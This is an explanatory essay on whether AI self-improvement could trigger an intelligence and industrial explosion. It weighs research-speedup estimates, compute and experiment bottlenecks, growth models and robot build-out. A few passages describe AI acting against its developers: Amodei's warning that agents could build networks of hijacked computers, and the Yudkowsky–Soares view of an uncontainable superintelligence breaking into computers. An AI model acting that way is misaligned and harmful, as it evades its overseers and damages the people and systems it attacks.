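In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked how much each improvement in AI helps researchers make the next. They measured AI's ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to this score. More capable AI then helps researchers get more done, so they find further improvements.

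Historically, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year, so doubling the effort roughly doubles the efficiency. The loop can therefore sustain itself if 4.5 extra points double the amount of research done, which requires each point to increase it by about 15%.

The best available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that its AI made them about four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since early 2025. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research effort by less than 50%, and each round of improvement would be smaller than the last.

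Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If so, the loop would be weaker still. However, 9% is an average over the whole period. The latest models may have added more per point than earlier ones, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising.

They also show how compute could weaken the loop. In one deliberately extreme example, an AI's ability is

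ability = training compute × the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute

Suppose that, with training compute fixed at 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles an AI's ability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. If real algorithms were like this, automated researchers could invent excellent methods that nobody had enough chips to use. Gundlach and colleagues' results are some evidence for this, but researchers may have found methods that suit large models only because companies kept building larger ones.

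AI may also speed up only some parts of the work, in which case the other parts limit the overall gain, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making programs run faster, so progress could speed up but soon slow again.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is more optimistic about the loop. In his model, the loop sustains itself only if AI can do a growing share of research tasks and can do them with less and less compute. When he varied his estimates within their ranges of uncertainty, the loop sustained itself in 49% of the simulations. The efficiency condition was usually harder to meet, and existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten.

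But "compute" in Tadepalli's model means only the compute that runs the AI researchers, not what they use for experiments. He says the model can't show whether a shortage of experimental compute would prevent an explosion. The 49% therefore applies only if experimental compute isn't the limit, and accounting for a shortage would probably lower that figure.

### What the companies measure

AI companies have data on how their own researchers work, but they choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025.

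Neither figure measures scientific progress. An agent that spends eight hours on a task may achieve more than a person would, or nothing. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and only a tiny share of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The company also had much more compute than in early 2025, so its researchers could have run more experiments without help from agents.

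OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, and says that compute may become a more important limit as others shrink. There is some evidence that its researchers already want more compute. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced model, Astra, for safety reasons. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that researchers had other experiments waiting, but only weakly, because a company that has already paid for its chips would rather use them for something minor than leave them idle.

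Results for individual workers vary even more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, compared with the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. Anthropic also says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Code is only one part of research, so eight times as much code needn't mean eight times as many useful experiments. An earlier controlled study found that AI made experienced programmers slower, but it tested tools from early 2025.

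Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure how much compute limits research by running randomised trials that give some teams extra researchers, others extra compute, and others both. If extra researchers helped much more on teams that also got extra compute, compute would be limiting what researchers could do. A cheaper version of the trial would use AI agents in place of people. Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

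### Practice outside the data centre

Even if AI research speeds up enormously, the resulting systems might not be much better at biology or business. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed predicts that an AI improving itself in isolation would keep getting better at tests without improving as much at the work the tests represent.

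Programming is an exception, according to Reed, because the internet contains code as well as writing about it. For most other work, it contains mainly descriptions and advice. He compares training a model on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently from each example wouldn't help if there were no useful examples.

Reed also doubts that companies can simulate the missing practice. In one test of programming ability, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. If grading is this unreliable for code, it may be even less reliable for running a company. Some of the necessary information also doesn't exist until customers choose what to buy, so no simulation could supply it.

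His argument resembles Kelly's claim that nobody could work out how a cell ages from the existing literature, but it covers an AI's skills as well as its knowledge. A study that DeBardeleben describes gives his argument slight support, though it covers only one AI system. The system combined scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it still found new connections between concepts, but new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point, so it seemed to be running short of new material.

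The best reply comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who also think that AI progress will probably speed up first on tasks that are easy to check. They suggest that a system working on such tasks might discover a much better way of learning, perhaps one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. A model that learned this way wouldn't need to know every job in advance, because it could learn each one quickly after starting it.

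Reed anticipates this and asks how researchers could recognise a good learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But they have more such problems than he suggests. They could hold back games, programming languages and branches of mathematics from the model's training, then measure how quickly it learns them. People learn to fly aircraft with brains that evolved for different tasks. A method that learned unfamiliar games in very few attempts might not work for running a company, but it would be surprising if it worked on nothing outside the tests.

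An AI could also practise much faster than one person once people let it do real work. If a million copies each worked for a day and shared what they learned, they would gain over 2,700 years of experience. How much this helps depends on how soon each copy finds out whether it did well. Copies negotiating contracts could learn from thousands of agreements in a day, but copies testing which drugs prevent dementia would wait years for their first results, however many were working.

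## How fast could science and technology move as a whole?

Fields differ so much that a forecast for science as a whole has to specify which fields it covers, what counts as progress and when the forecast period begins. In several of the best-known forecasts, the period begins when machines can think as well as the best human scientists, so these forecasts could be right about the speed of progress even if machines reach that level late.

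### What people expect

In 2008 Kelly expected more intelligence to speed up science but not to cause a sudden break with the past. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy and society over decades, as electricity did. Their argument is mostly about the use of AI, which is slow because companies have to learn what a new tool is good for and reorganise their work around it. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the largest effects of electricity on productivity took 40 years to appear. Adoption could be this slow even if laboratories made discoveries much faster.

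Amodei predicted in 2024 that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He was open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think it more likely than not that AI will produce a century of technological progress in a decade, beginning soon after it matches human researchers. They count science, engineering and other intellectual advances as progress, so their forecast could come true even if medicine hardly sped up.

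Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the fastest change. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a machine far more intelligent than people would find routes to powerful technology that people haven't thought of. In *We'd Lose*, on the book's website, they call trying to contain such a machine or keep up with it "a dicey affair".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but he now wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Earlier that year, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel that he expected change to be "extremely fast, but not instant", partly because businesses take time to adopt new tools. Patel doubted that adoption explains much of the delay. He said that companies hire people all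 the time, and that an AI should be easier to take on because it can read all of a company's files in minutes. Amodei answered that legal and security checks had led large firms to start using his company's programming tool months later than individual programmers. A delay of months is a weak reason to expect change to take decades, though most tools are harder to adopt than programming tools.

### Why a thousand years in ten may be easier than a hundred in one

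Amodei's two judgements differ even though 1,000 years of progress in ten years is the same average pace as 100 years in one. He attributes the difference to a constant delay. Each experiment or new piece of hardware takes a certain amount of time, and researchers have to go through several rounds to learn what they can't deduce.

He thinks a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish, and that researchers would need "a few tries". Five to ten years would allow five to ten consecutive tries, but a single year would allow only one, so everything would have to work the first time. More researchers working in parallel can make more discoveries in the same ten years, but they can't fit a second consecutive try into a single year.

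A toy model shows why ten times as much progress need not take ten times as long. Amodei estimates that biologists make roughly one major discovery a year, or about 100 a century. Suppose that each builds on one earlier discovery, picked at random. The longest chain is then about ten discoveries long on average if there are 100 discoveries, and about 16 if there are 1,000. If each discovery takes six months and there are enough laboratories to work on every chain at once, 100 discoveries take five years and 1,000 take eight.

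Real discoveries often build on several earlier ones, which makes the chains longer. Amodei believes that many of the major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, but he doesn't trace the dependencies among them. He also includes a doubled human lifespan in his compressed century, and admits in a footnote that nobody may know within ten years whether it has happened.

### A century of progress in twenty steps

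As an invented example, suppose a century of progress contains 20 steps that must happen one after another, and each takes six months. Even if all the thinking is instantaneous, the steps take ten years. If each took one month, they would take 20 months.

To see how a step might shrink that much, suppose the six months consist of three months running the experiment, two waiting for approval and one waiting for equipment.

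| Change | Time per step | Time for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 10 years |
| Equipment is always ready | 5 months | 8 years 4 months |
| Approval takes no time | 4 months | 6 years 8 months |
| Experiments run three times as fast | 4 months | 6 years 8 months |
| All three | 1 month | 1 year 8 months |

None of the three changes alone saves more than a third of the time, but together they save five sixths, which is another example of Amdahl's law. Someone who expects very rapid progress therefore has to expect quicker experiments, lighter rules and faster construction at the same time.

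The project's length is also proportional to the number of steps. With ten six-month steps instead of 20, it takes five years. With 60 steps, it takes 30 years at six months each, or five years at one month each. Under a pessimistic assumption of 100 steps of a year each, it takes a century, so AI would not speed up progress at all.

The length of a step changes the answer more than any other assumption in the example, because it can range from hours for a small software experiment to ten years for a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia. The number of steps is harder to estimate, since the steps of the next century haven't happened yet and a better reasoner might skip some of them.

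### The model behind "a century in a decade"

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't count steps. They use a formula from economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. λ is set to 0.75 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so a hundred times the effort makes progress only about 30 times as fast. β is set to 2.4 because ideas get harder to find. With these values, research effort has to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress.

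They expect it to grow far more than that. Even if companies can no longer train larger models and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, they estimate a ten-million-fold increase in the decade after AI matches human researchers. (One passage gives ten billion, but their table and model use ten million.) The formula then yields over 300 years of progress.

This treats research as pure thinking, as they acknowledge. To allow for experiments and equipment, they replace S with

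research effort = (cognitive work)^0.7 × (physical work and equipment)^0.3

and conclude that AI might have to supply another ten times as much cognitive work. That is easily available in their forecast. But this formula is the CES function with an elasticity of exactly 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Sceptics reject precisely that assumption. With the same shares, an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed supply of physical inputs, research effort can't exceed 3.3 times its present level, and progress can't be more than about 2.5 times as fast. A tenfold pace would require an elasticity of at least about 0.7, even if ideas didn't get harder to find.

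Their paper also includes a less favourable model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. In it, a growing population of AI researchers does the work that can run in parallel first, so each additional researcher has less to do. The pace of progress then grows only with the logarithm of research effort. The ten-million-fold increase makes progress about 13 times as fast, and making it ten times as fast takes about 160,000 times the effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear in this model, especially once ideas also get harder to find.

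They give several reasons for still expecting a century of progress in a decade. One is that overall progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could make up for slow progress elsewhere. This argument is stronger for the number of discoveries than for living standards, because the fields that improve fastest tend to become a smaller part of the economy, as Aghion and colleagues pointed out.

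MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to use scarce equipment extremely well. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best ones. Such planning could save a lot where researchers now choose experiments badly, but it can't reduce the number of tests below the minimum set by how much each result can reveal. Their better argument is that the amount of equipment won't stay fixed, because people would have a strong incentive to build more, first with human workers and then with robots.

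### The short run and the long run

In economics, the short run is a period in which some inputs are fixed, and the long run is one in which all of them can change. In the short run, a laboratory with more intelligence than it can use has to wait for the instruments it already owns. In the long run, it can use the extra intelligence to develop better ones. That is why Amodei expects the limits on intelligence to loosen over time.

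Suppose the researchers with 20 steps of six months also start developing a method that would cut each step to one month. This takes three years. Meanwhile they finish six steps the old way, and the remaining 14 then take 14 months. The whole project takes four years and two months instead of ten years. If the method takes nine years to develop, it saves only ten months.

Some of Amodei's readers think he underestimates how many bottlenecks AI could get around, since it might put more thought into them than humanity has ever put into any subject. They add that even if experiments limit progress, AI could first work on robots or very small machines that run experiments faster, then use these for everything else.

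This seems right about what is possible, but someone must build and test each workaround before relying on it. Ageing clocks, for instance, can't replace long trials until long studies have validated them.

The objection is a good reason not to name a permanent limit, but a weaker reason to expect the first new methods within a year or two, because researchers will develop those with today's instruments. The second generation of methods could take less time to develop than the first, since researchers would have better tools, unless those tools mainly speed up other kinds of work.

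### How quickly robots and factories could multiply

Laboratories also need buildings, power and machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast an economy could produce these if AI and robots did all the work. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself.

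Binder estimates that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without extra workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce. If factories can build robots to serve as their workers, it makes sense to reinvest much more. The robots are a small part of the cost. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour employee pays for itself in six weeks.

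Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, so slow experiments wouldn't limit the growth it projects, which comes from a country building more of what it already knows how to build. The calculation does assume AI that can do any human job and control robots well enough for factory work, and critics can reasonably doubt both.

Growth would at first be slower than the headline figure. If such an AI arrived today, Binder expects total production would take several years to double, because the machine tools that make robots are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two, so research groups would have about four times as much electricity after six years if their share stayed the same.

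More factories would allow more experiments and shorten the wait for equipment, but a lab culture would still take a night to grow. Binder's tables also cover only known products. They show how quickly industry could make a thousand more electron microscopes, but not how long it would take to invent a better one.

Binder argues that regulation would slow growth but probably not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would quickly become richer than its neighbours. Forethought, which interviewed him for its podcast, reports that he expects roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. The competitive pressure is plausible, but countries have restricted profitable technologies before, and Amodei gives nuclear power as one example.

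Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss much faster growth in three phases, including the case for output that doubles every week. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without them, and finally machines build products atom by atom. Weekly doubling couldn't last long, because about 13 doublings from today's energy use would require as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, unless production became more efficient. The last phase also depends on technology that nobody has built yet, so it has to wait for the kind of experiments that Binder's estimate avoids.

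### How much warning institutions would get

To illustrate a century of progress in a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People don't think any faster, as if they lived through the real century but were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that its leaders would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

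Technology would also change more during procedures that take a fixed time. The FDA, for example, must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would change as much in those 15 days as it now does in five months.

The thought experiment speeds up construction along with everything else. The first full-size reactor for making plutonium took about a year to build, but in the imagined history it would have to be finished in about five weeks. If AI can't shorten such projects much, governments will have more time to respond to new technologies that need large plants or long trials, and they may be able to see the plants being built. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that faster technological progress could lag the arrival of capable AI researchers by a few years, but they expect this lag only to delay the century in a decade.

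Governments would get much less warning of attacks that require only computers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to 12 months, AI agents acting against their developers' wishes could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a company head's warning about his own industry's products, not a measurement, but the slowness of laboratory work is no reason to doubt it.

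Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety research. He wants AI companies to agree on voluntary standards while governments work on laws, because laws take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Slow experiments would give these institutions more time to deal with new medicines or weapons, but not with the models themselves, which companies can improve and release without waiting for laboratory experiments.

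### Could one actor get far ahead?

The length of each step also determines how much a head start matters. In the example with 20 steps, a country with a two-year lead is four steps ahead of its rival if each step takes six months. If each step takes one month, the country completes all 20 steps, a century of progress, before its rival starts.

The rival may catch up faster than this suggests. It can copy published results, avoid approaches that failed and sometimes steal designs. It could also use AI to infer how a new product works, but it would still have to build the factories.

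Binder calculates that if two countries start at the same size and both double their output every year, a two-year head start gives one country four times its rival's production. When he assumes that an economy reinvests only half of its output, production doubles every 20 months and the advantage falls to 2.3 times. If output takes four years to double, as electricity generation does at the start of Binder's build-out, the advantage is only 1.4 times, and a rival that began with one and a half times as much industry would still be ahead.

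Davidson and MacAskill ask whether the leading country could eventually outgrow the rest of the world combined. They also consider whether an authoritarian state might be slower to develop advanced AI but faster to build the industry, in which case the leader in AI would not end up with the most factories.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligent machine needn't win an industrial race, because it could find a shortcut that its rivals don't know exists. Whether it could do so quickly depends on how many real tests the shortcut needs and how long each takes. If the shortcut is mainly software, such as a way to break into other countries' computers, each test might take seven hours, like the small AI experiment described earlier. A rival one month behind would then be about 100 successive experiments behind.
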